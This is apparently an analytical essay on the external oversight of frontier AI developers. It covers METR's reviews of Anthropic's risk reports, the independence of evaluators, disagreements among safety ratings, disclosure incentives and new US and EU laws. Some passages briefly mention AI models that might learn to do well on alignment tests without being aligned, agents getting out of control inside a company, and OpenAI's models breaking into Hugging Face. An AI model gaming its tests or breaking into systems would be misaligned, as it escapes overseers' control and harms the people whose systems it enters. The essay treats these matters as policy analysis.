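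The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because a model that has helped to double the pace of AI progress can count as "highly capable" under Anthropic's scaling policy, which triggers its rules on delaying development and on external review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone reading only the public sentence would have thought the company had a larger margin.

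METR's work with several companies suggests that heavy redaction isn't inevitable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and look at non-public evidence. When METR announced the report, it explained that each company could decide which of its private evidence appeared, but none had editorial control. METR says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR was assessing whether AI agents could get out of control inside a company, which may involve fewer trade secrets than an account of how fast Anthropic does research.

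### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic requires its evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it. Very few organisations have this expertise, and most of them have some tie to the companies they would evaluate.

The most obvious tie between evaluators and developers is money. METR did its September assessment under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic is directly paying its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. To its credit, Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a shared fund or from government, and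 that neither source exists yet. But with that much business at stake, Accenture has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, and there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

The harshest critic of the arrangement thinks that METR is compromised too. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. The essay appeared after Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. SE Gyges makes four main objections:

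- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that also hosts some of those employees.
- It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money.
- It has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

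The essay also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. The author suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. The connection through Holden Karnofsky is better documented. He used to run the foundation, which funded the organisation from which METR later split off, and he now works at Anthropic, where he co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

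None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. It has reported that Anthropic miscounted a survey, that Anthropic's case against misalignment was far from adequate, and that the company may have crossed a threshold without saying so, all of which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to write. But in May, October and November, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk while criticising the argument for it. The record so far is consistent with either an accurate reviewer finding that the risk really was low, or a reviewer willing to criticise details but reluctant to deliver the one verdict that could force Anthropic to stop.

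The objection about revocable access is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic chose METR, decides how long it stays, and controls the redactions, and even an evaluator with no friends at the company would know this.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that would remain even if METR were perfectly independent. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standard claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the tests. METR therefore has to use its judgment, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against agreed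 rules. Other researchers can't develop standards from METR's judgment if they can't see what it is based on.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### AVERI's levels of assurance

When METR or Accenture publishes a favourable conclusion, readers need to know how much the evaluator could see. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a common scale for this, with four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit.

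At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and see limited non-public information. This is close to what the better outside testers already do. The second and third levels each give auditors more access to the company's internal information and practices, so they rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth level, auditors would have continuous access and checks that would work even if the company was trying to deceive them. Governments might want that much certainty before relying on an international agreement about AI.

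METR's October review would sit near the bottom of such a scale, because its only source was Anthropic's internal report. The team with desks and laptops at Anthropic should be able to do better, since it can look for things the company didn't think to write down. But the team is still far from the fourth level, which makes little sense if the company can ask its auditors to leave.

A scale like this would make it harder for a company to present a quick look at one model as a full audit. It wouldn't settle who pays, and an auditor at a high level of the scale could still publish a heavily redacted report. Readers would then know roughly how much of the evidence the auditor had seen, but they would be no better able to check the conclusion themselves.

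## Why the raters rank the same companies differently

SaferAI scored Meta's safety framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI Lab Watch ranked the two companies in the opposite order, with Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

Ten companies have scores from at least two of the four main raters. The second column comes from AI Lab Watch's (2025) scorecard dated 13 July, which gave Google DeepMind 21%. The third column gives scores from Wan and colleagues, who scored Google as a whole. The last column comes from the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

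| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Transparency index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| What it rates | Commitments in safety frameworks | Actions against extreme risks | Information made public | Safety practices in general |
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 46 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 35 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 41 | 2.01 |
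| Meta | 21% | 5% | 31 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 14 | 0.65 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 39 | – |
| DeepSeek | – | 1% | 32 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 18 | 0.33 |

Only the order of the companies can usefully be compared across columns, because a point means something different in each one. That order varies. For instance, DeepSeek scores 18 points higher than xAI on transparency but ranks below xAI on both of the other lists that include DeepSeek.

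### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have faced this problem for longer, because the agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Different agencies' credit ratings correlate at 0.99, partly because creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default.

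Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Raters differ in scope when they consider different things, as when only one looks at lobbying. They differ in measurement when they judge the same thing in different ways, as when one rates a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much each thing matters. To separate the three, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

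Those shares depend partly on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. The same three sources of disagreement apply to AI ratings, though the percentages may differ.

The raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because they assess different things. SaferAI reads only safety frameworks, while Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch also scored what companies had done, in seven categories. He gave Google DeepMind 29% for risk assessment and 56% for supporting safety research, compared with 1% and 28% for Meta. After weighting, these two categories account for about 11.5 points of Google DeepMind's 16-point lead. SaferAI gives a company no credit for running a test or publishing research unless its framework commits it to such work. Meta did well with SaferAI because its framework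 sets out concrete scenarios of how a model could lead to catastrophe. SaferAI gave it 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve companies.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's panel show the clearest difference in measurement. The institute bases its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's four dimensions, so the scope is nearly the same. Yet the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+, level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Meta's a D+. Different weights can't explain the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. In SaferAI's scoring, Google DeepMind clearly leads Meta only in risk treatment, by seven points, so even a reviewer who considered only that dimension would have had little reason to grade them a full letter apart. The panel must have judged the frameworks differently, or let other knowledge of the companies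 affect its grades.

Berg and colleagues found signs of the second problem in their own field. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in the others, and this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The AI Safety Index's grades could reflect a similar effect. In the Summer 2026 edition, none of the top three companies gets a lower letter grade in any of the six domains than a company ranked below it, though Meta, in fourth place, does worse on current harms than the two companies just below it. SaferAI's ranking, by contrast, changes from one dimension to the next. The Index's published grades are not enough to tell whether the panel's opinion of a company in one domain influences its grades in others, or whether companies that take safety seriously do better at everything.

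Small differences in a criterion can also change a score. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published score sheets that follow SaferAI's criteria and numbering. One sheet, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), gives Meta 90% for stating the maximum risk it will accept, while SaferAI's later study gives it 75%. The sheet requires a stated limit on "most" risks, and the study requires one on all of them.

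The choice of weights matters mainly when companies' scores are close. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, but if risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by roughly 22% to 21%. At AI Lab Watch, no choice of weights could put Meta ahead, because Google DeepMind scored higher in all seven categories. OpenAI finished four points behind Google DeepMind there, but it would be slightly ahead if a reader ignored the categories for research and planning, which make up a fifth of the total. Stein-Perlman described his scores and weights as "largely judgment calls", so changing the weights this way wouldn't be a misuse of the scorecard.

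### A rank correlation for five companies

All four raters scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two raters' rankings are, using the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. With five companies, the correlation is 1 minus one-twentieth of that sum.

SaferAI's order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI. The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index has the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Those two companies differ by one rank each, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

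Google ranks second on the transparency index, OpenAI third and Meta fourth. Stanford CRFM's results page lists Meta before OpenAI, but the score drops it reports since 2024 leave OpenAI ahead.

| | AI Lab Watch | Transparency index | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| AI Lab Watch | – | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Transparency index | – | – | 0.9 |

These higher figures can't fairly be compared with the 0.54 for sustainability ratings, because Berg and colleagues had hundreds of companies and used the scores themselves rather than rankings. Five companies can be ranked in only 120 orders, so a random ranking would correlate with another rater's at 0.9 or higher one time in 24, and at 0.7 or higher about one time in nine.

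The correlation also depends on which edition of the AI Safety Index is used. The Winter 2025 edition is closer in time to the frameworks SaferAI read, and its correlation with SaferAI is 0.7. The edition further from those frameworks in time has a higher correlation, and the whole difference comes from Meta and xAI swapping places. In the Winter 2025 edition, xAI was slightly ahead.

The raters agree mostly on which companies come first and last. Every column of the table has Anthropic at the top of these five and xAI at the bottom. Without those two, the correlation between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch drops from 0.7 to −0.5. Three companies are an even smaller sample than five, but the raters clearly don't agree about the middle three.

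The oddest result is that AI Lab Watch and the transparency index rank the five companies in the same order, though Stein-Perlman assessed whether companies were preparing for catastrophe and Wan and colleagues assessed what they had made public. The two ratings don't seem to measure much the same thing. If they did, the transparency index should agree at least as well with AI Lab Watch's category for sharing information about risks, but that correlation is only 0.5. In that category, xAI came third of the five with 28%, and Google DeepMind got 13%.

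### What the raters have in common

Three of these four raters borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's dimensions and evidence, as well as Stein-Perlman's list of safety research. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded hacking thresholds that xAI had put in a draft of its framework and later removed.

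The high correlations probably don't come from this borrowing. Without the safety frameworks domain, the Summer 2026 index would still put the five companies in the same order, since the other domains rank them much the same way. The panel also doesn't simply adopt SaferAI's view. Meta had the highest score of the five for both risk analysis and risk identification on SaferAI's July 2025 score sheets, but the lowest overall score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published the same month.

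All four raters depend heavily on what companies publish, which is a more serious problem. The Future of Life Institute and the transparency index also collect answers from companies, but those are the companies' own accounts too. If a company describes its safeguards too favourably, every rater may give it too much credit, and their agreement will look like confirmation. METR, for instance, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public. All four raters ranked Anthropic first without being able to see those examples, so their rankings don't rebut METR's finding.

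The raters also share a bias against companies that publish little. A developer with good private safeguards but few publications would get low ratings from all of them. A fifth rater who read the same documents would make those ratings look more reliable without making them more likely to be right.

### Whether the ratings complement each other

Stelling and colleagues argue that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety. SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's ratings, for example, could both be right, because Meta could have written slightly firmer commitments than Google DeepMind while doing far less testing and research.

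The argument is less convincing for SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's panel when both are grading frameworks. SaferAI found Google DeepMind's framework about as good as Meta's and much worse than OpenAI's. In December 2025 the panel gave Google DeepMind the same letter grade as OpenAI and put it well above Meta. Part of the explanation may be that SaferAI scores how detailed a commitment is, whereas the panel can also judge whether it is any good. But almost any disagreement could be explained this way, and then nobody would discover a rater's mistakes. It is better to look at the raters' reasons. Readers can use SaferAI's to check whether it misread Google DeepMind's framework, but the panel's published comments are too brief for the same check.

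Merging the ratings into one standard wouldn't solve this. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising sustainability ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage anyone from improving it. They also found that the ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns, which researchers can check ratings against. Raters of AI developers have no comparable outcome, and averaging their four scores would mostly hide why they differ.

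Comparing the five companies two at a time gives ten pairs, and all four raters agree on the order of seven of them, even when the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index is included. They rank Anthropic above each of the other four, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. The order of the other three pairs (OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI) depends on the rater or the edition.

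Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is the least secure of the seven. SaferAI puts Anthropic ahead by a single point, and Wang and colleagues narrowly ranked OpenAI first in their study of White House commitments. The gap between either company and xAI is much more secure, as long as readers take it as a comparison of published commitments and documented practices.

For most purposes, comparing companies on a specific question is more useful than comparing their overall ranks. Someone who wants to know which developers disclose their training data needs only the transparency index's indicators on that topic and can ignore the other three ratings. SaferAI's one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind is weak evidence about the quality of their safety testing, because it is based on what the companies have promised.

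## What a rater can conclude when a developer stays silent

All four ratings depend on what developers publish, so raters often have to score a developer on something it hasn't mentioned. A developer that publishes nothing about protecting its model weights may have no protection, may have good protection but keep the details secret, or may consider its precautions too routine to describe.

Further evidence sometimes helps, as when Inflection told the Brennan Center that it encrypted its weights, or when an adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4. When there is no such evidence, a rater has to choose a score without knowing what the developer did.

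### How raters score silence

In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation", because companies control what they disclose. It therefore favours indicators on which the public evidence shows real differences between companies. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, for instance, so the index doesn't assess it. This makes the index fairer but leaves out one of the main defences against the theft of a dangerous model.

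The institute is less careful in its advice to companies. It tells xAI to build a substantial safety team because there is "no evidence" of a meaningful one, but xAI didn't answer the survey and may have a team it hasn't described. The institute's advice that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud "establish and publicize" a whistleblower policy is better, because it makes sense whether they have no policy or just haven't published one.

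SaferAI gives a framework 0% on any criterion the framework doesn't mention. Stelling and colleagues define that score as "no evidence that the Provider has considered or addressed this aspect". That definition goes too far, because they read only the frameworks and the evidence may be elsewhere. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, but SaferAI didn't count it. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents.

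Explaining an omission doesn't necessarily earn a developer a good score. Cohere wrote that it had left out nuclear and radiological risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because research on these dangers was too immature. SaferAI gave it no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions. The reason may have been poor, but Cohere's readers know that the omission was deliberate.

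Whether a developer's silence should score zero depends on what the rating measures. A zero is right for the transparency index, which measures disclosure itself. It is also reasonable for a rating of public commitments, since a promise that no outsider can read isn't public. But a rater who gives a zero for conduct is counting an unknown as a failure.

A rater of conduct could publish a range instead of a single score. Suppose a company clearly meets four of ten indicators, clearly fails two and publishes nothing about the other four. Its true score is between 40% and 80%. A reader who sees only "40%" can't distinguish this company from one that clearly fails six.

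### The unraveling argument

Economic theory gives raters some reason to assume the worst about silent companies. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, almost every company has a reason to disclose how good it is, a result known as unraveling.

Suppose five developers have true safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it without expense or other drawbacks. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they assume each silent developer has the average score of those still silent. If nobody discloses, that average is 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 discloses too. That leaves 10 and 30, with an average of 20, so the developer with 30 discloses. Readers can then infer that the last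 silent developer has a score of 10.

If disclosing is equivalent to losing 15 points, the process stops sooner. The developer with 50 still discloses, because it ends up with 35 instead of the 30 it would get by staying silent. The developer with 30 would end up with only 15 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and gets 20, the average of its score and the worst developer's.

The argument also depends on readers becoming more suspicious of silence as other developers speak. If readers always assume that a silent developer scores 50, only the developers that score 70 and 90 gain by speaking, and the two worst look much better than they are.

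The table shows who discloses under each assumption, and adds a rater that scores silence as zero.

| Score given to a silent developer | Who discloses if it is free | Who discloses if it costs 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of those still silent | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50, 70, 90 |
| Always 50 | 70, 90 | 70, 90 |
| Always 0 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 30, 50, 70, 90 |

Scoring silence as zero gets developers to disclose the most information. Zero is a poor estimate of quality, since even the worst developer deserves a 10, but the error is small as long as developers disclose to avoid a zero. If they don't care about the rating, a developer with a true score of 90 might also stay silent, and the rater would be wrong by 90 points.

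Some evidence from the AI Safety Index fits the argument. In the Summer 2026 edition, all five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that didn't. However, answering can itself raise a company's grade, which may explain part of the pattern.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a company can prove what it discloses. If readers can't check, a developer with a score of 10 can claim a 90 as easily as the best developer can, and readers have no reason to believe either. Readers can't check many claims about AI safety, such as Anthropic's claims about its internal monitoring. METR thought less of that monitoring after seeing unpublished examples.

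The argument also assumes that each developer knows its own score. A company that has never run an experiment has no result to publish or hide. Companies may also know little about how customers use their models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was questioned about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, and conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system.

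Disclosure carries legal risk, especially when a developer makes a precise promise. Under New York's new law, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A careful company might choose vague wording only because its lawyers insisted. Vague wording is still some evidence against a company, because a precise promise is less risky for a developer that is confident of keeping it. But it is weaker evidence than it would be if breaking a promise carried no legal penalty.

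Secrecy about security causes a different problem. Suppose the developer with 90 can't disclose anything because the details would help attackers, while the other four can disclose freely. The developers with 70 and 50 still disclose. The remaining three, with 10, 30 and 90, average 43, so the developer with 30 now prefers to stay silent. Readers underrate the best developer by 47 points, and the two worst benefit from its good reason for secrecy. An independent reviewer who sees the details and publishes only a conclusion could solve this, if readers trust the reviewer.

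Disclosure is worthwhile to a company only if people who matter to it notice. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework is unlikely to check whether its developer has an internal auditor. If most customers behave this way, a developer loses very little by staying silent.

### Better writing or better practice

A company could study SaferAI's 65 criteria and raise its score without changing how it builds or tests its models. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage commitments "made primarily for reputational benefit", and that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that promises a lot.

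A rater that reads only a developer's policies can miss how the developer acts in practice. The Future of Life Institute considers the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but it also found that Meta was undermining the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Still, what a company publishes is connected to what it does. Staff have to agree on a threshold before the company can publish it, and a written rule gives employees and watchdogs something to cite when managers ignore it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had written down which safeguards a High model needed. A detailed framework is therefore some evidence that a company is careful, though probably weaker evidence once companies know what raters reward. Ratings of published documents are most useful for identifying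 what a company has failed to promise.

### Evidence that developers don't fully control

The Future of Life Institute prefers companies' own documents but credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies hadn't disclosed. The study of White House commitments excluded leaks and press reports. This made its scoring more uniform, but a company could hide a bad practice by not publishing it.

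A leaked document can show what a company's staff wrote when they didn't expect outsiders to read it. However, the leaker chooses which document to release, and readers may not know whether managers later rejected it. A whistleblower can supply that context and answer questions, though often only about one team's work. Journalists can check an allegation with other people and ask the company about it. But they concentrate on famous companies, so a rater can't conclude much about Naver's safeguards from the lack of a scandal there.

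Lawsuits have an advantage over all of these, because a court can order a company to produce documents and make its staff testify under oath. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides, and such cases could reveal what the companies knew. But a complaint is only one side's account, and a private lawsuit usually begins after someone has been harmed, so it is a poor way to learn about a missing safeguard that hasn't yet led to harm.

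Departing staff can speak sooner, and some know exactly what a company left out of its publications. Suppose the lead writer of a developer's safety reports quits and calls the company's culture broken. Few people would be better placed to judge those reports, so a rater would have reason to read them more sceptically. But by criticising the culture, the writer wouldn't have identified a missing test or a false claim. A rater could reasonably consider the complaint when grading the developer's culture, but not when grading its protection of model weights.

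These sources contain mostly bad news, and more of it about companies that reporters follow closely. A rater that deducted points for every scandal would therefore favour obscure developers. A rater can more safely use outside evidence to correct a particular score, as the institute did with Meta's whistleblowing policy.

### What the new laws make public

Lawmakers can remove some of the ambiguity by requiring companies to cover certain subjects. California was the first American state to do so, with SB 53. The European Union, New York and Illinois also have rules, but much of the information goes only to officials.

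| | What the public gets | What officials get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of training content | Technical documentation on request; safety frameworks | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks; reasons for changes; summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
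| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus redacted audit reports | Much the same as New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

Under the European rules, developers disclose information mainly to officials. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but the code only recommends that they publish it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories with the most advanced models must also give the office their safety frameworks. The clearest gain for the public is the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains.

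Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The replies go to the office, so raters can use them only if someone publishes them.

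Officials can depend on voluntary disclosure as much as raters do. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The Chinese-language article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports his complaint and describes new channels for reporting violations to the AI Office. One is for whistleblowers and another is open to any person or organisation, so a watchdog could use it.

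New York's law gives raters more to read. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to describe "in detail" how it handles ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models it uses internally. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A delay like Google's three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break this rule.

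The provision on redactions is the most useful one for interpreting silence because it helps a rater distinguish a secret practice from a missing one. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If a framework neither covers one of the ten subjects nor marks a redaction, the developer has probably broken the law. However, a developer could satisfy the rule with a thin description, and a great deal can count as a trade secret.

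New York keeps two kinds of developer reports from the public by exempting them from its freedom of information law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, and they normally send it a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. From 2028 the office will report on incidents to the governor and legislative leaders, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so a rater couldn't identify the company involved even from a leaked copy. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing the confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, but the public still wouldn't see them.

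New York is still building its capacity to enforce these rules. Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* reports that the oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September. The office has since opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that regulators may add publication requirements later and that lawmakers dropped an early plan to make developers hire outside auditors.

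Illinois adopted that idea on 6 July, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits, write Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy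 of the report.

An audit would give raters evidence about a company's conduct from someone who had looked inside the company. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, not whether the company's thresholds are low enough to prevent a disaster, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

The Illinois text also protects employees responsible for handling the risk of safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to managers, the state, or federal authorities. That section doesn't mention journalists or watchdogs, and the law exempts employees' reports from public records requests. An employee who reports a missing safeguard this way may get it added, but raters may never learn it was missing.

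## Whether ratings and watchdog reports change what developers do

New York and Illinois will soon give raters more to read, but ratings change what developers do only if someone acts on them. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, examined eight American disclosure systems to find out why some work and others don't. They describe an "action cycle" that begins when a law makes companies produce new information. Users notice the information, work out what it means for them and act on it. The companies then notice what users are doing, work out what that means for their business, and respond.

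Even a completed cycle may not achieve its goal. Suppose shoppers use nutrition labels to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the labels had an effect but weren't effective, because Congress wanted to reduce heart disease. Likewise, a developer that adds a paragraph to its safety framework to please a rater has responded to the rating, but this makes nobody safer unless its staff also change what they do.

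### Restaurants and hospitals

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a successful public rating. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display an A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, understand it without training, and can walk to another restaurant. Fung and colleagues cite early research by Jin and Leslie, who found that restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

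The last finding has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found the same apparent drop in illness in other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit the region before the grades were introduced, so illness was likely to fall anyway.

Disclosure rules have had discouraging results in hospitals. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Some states made hospitals disclose their errors, but Fung and colleagues judged these systems ineffective. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take a long investigation, and few people witness the errors. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor instead, and many have little choice of hospital.

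AI safety is more like hospital care than restaurant hygiene, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control, and outsiders rarely see failures inside a company. AI ratings also do less to help people protect themselves than restaurant or hospital ratings do. A diner can avoid food poisoning by avoiding a dirty kitchen, but avoiding a reckless AI developer doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic that its model helps cause.

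### Who uses the ratings

Ordinary customers therefore have little to gain from looking up a safety grade. They tend to complain about problems that affect them directly. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against major AI companies in a database run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The complaints covered matters such as deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content.

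Business customers have more reason to care, because a supplier's failure can cause failures in their own business. After the AI Safety Index came out in July 2026, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the trade publication eWeek, called the index more useful for judging how a supplier is run than for ranking products. It advised purchasing teams to ask suppliers for current test results, incident plans and explanations of any material change to their safety commitments. The index evidently reached people who write for AI buyers, but the article doesn't show that any buyer changed supplier.

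Employees can act on a rating without leaving the company. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may well have heard this from staff, but he has an interest in saying it, and the article gives no example. He also said that more than half the companies had answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first. Participation has stopped growing, though, with five of eight companies answering for Winter 2025 and five of nine for Summer 2026.

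Investors may matter more as developers start selling shares to the public. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company pitched investors on its stock market listing. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A C+ from a nonprofit seems unlikely to impose such costs or lead a developer to redesign its models.

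Journalists can inform officials who have real power. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that the two leading developers, along with security researchers, were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) notes that two days later Florida's attorney general cited that reporting when he asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The influence is clear because he named his source, but that source was a news story about incidents, and no rater contributed to it.

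Advocates don't always use the raters' work, even when it fits their argument. In July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, told the FTC that seven companies had failed to keep their White House commitments. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) supports this with a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*. By then Wang and colleagues had scored all seven companies on each commitment. Their study would have been a better source, though it would have supported a more cautious claim, since it found missing evidence rather than broken commitments.

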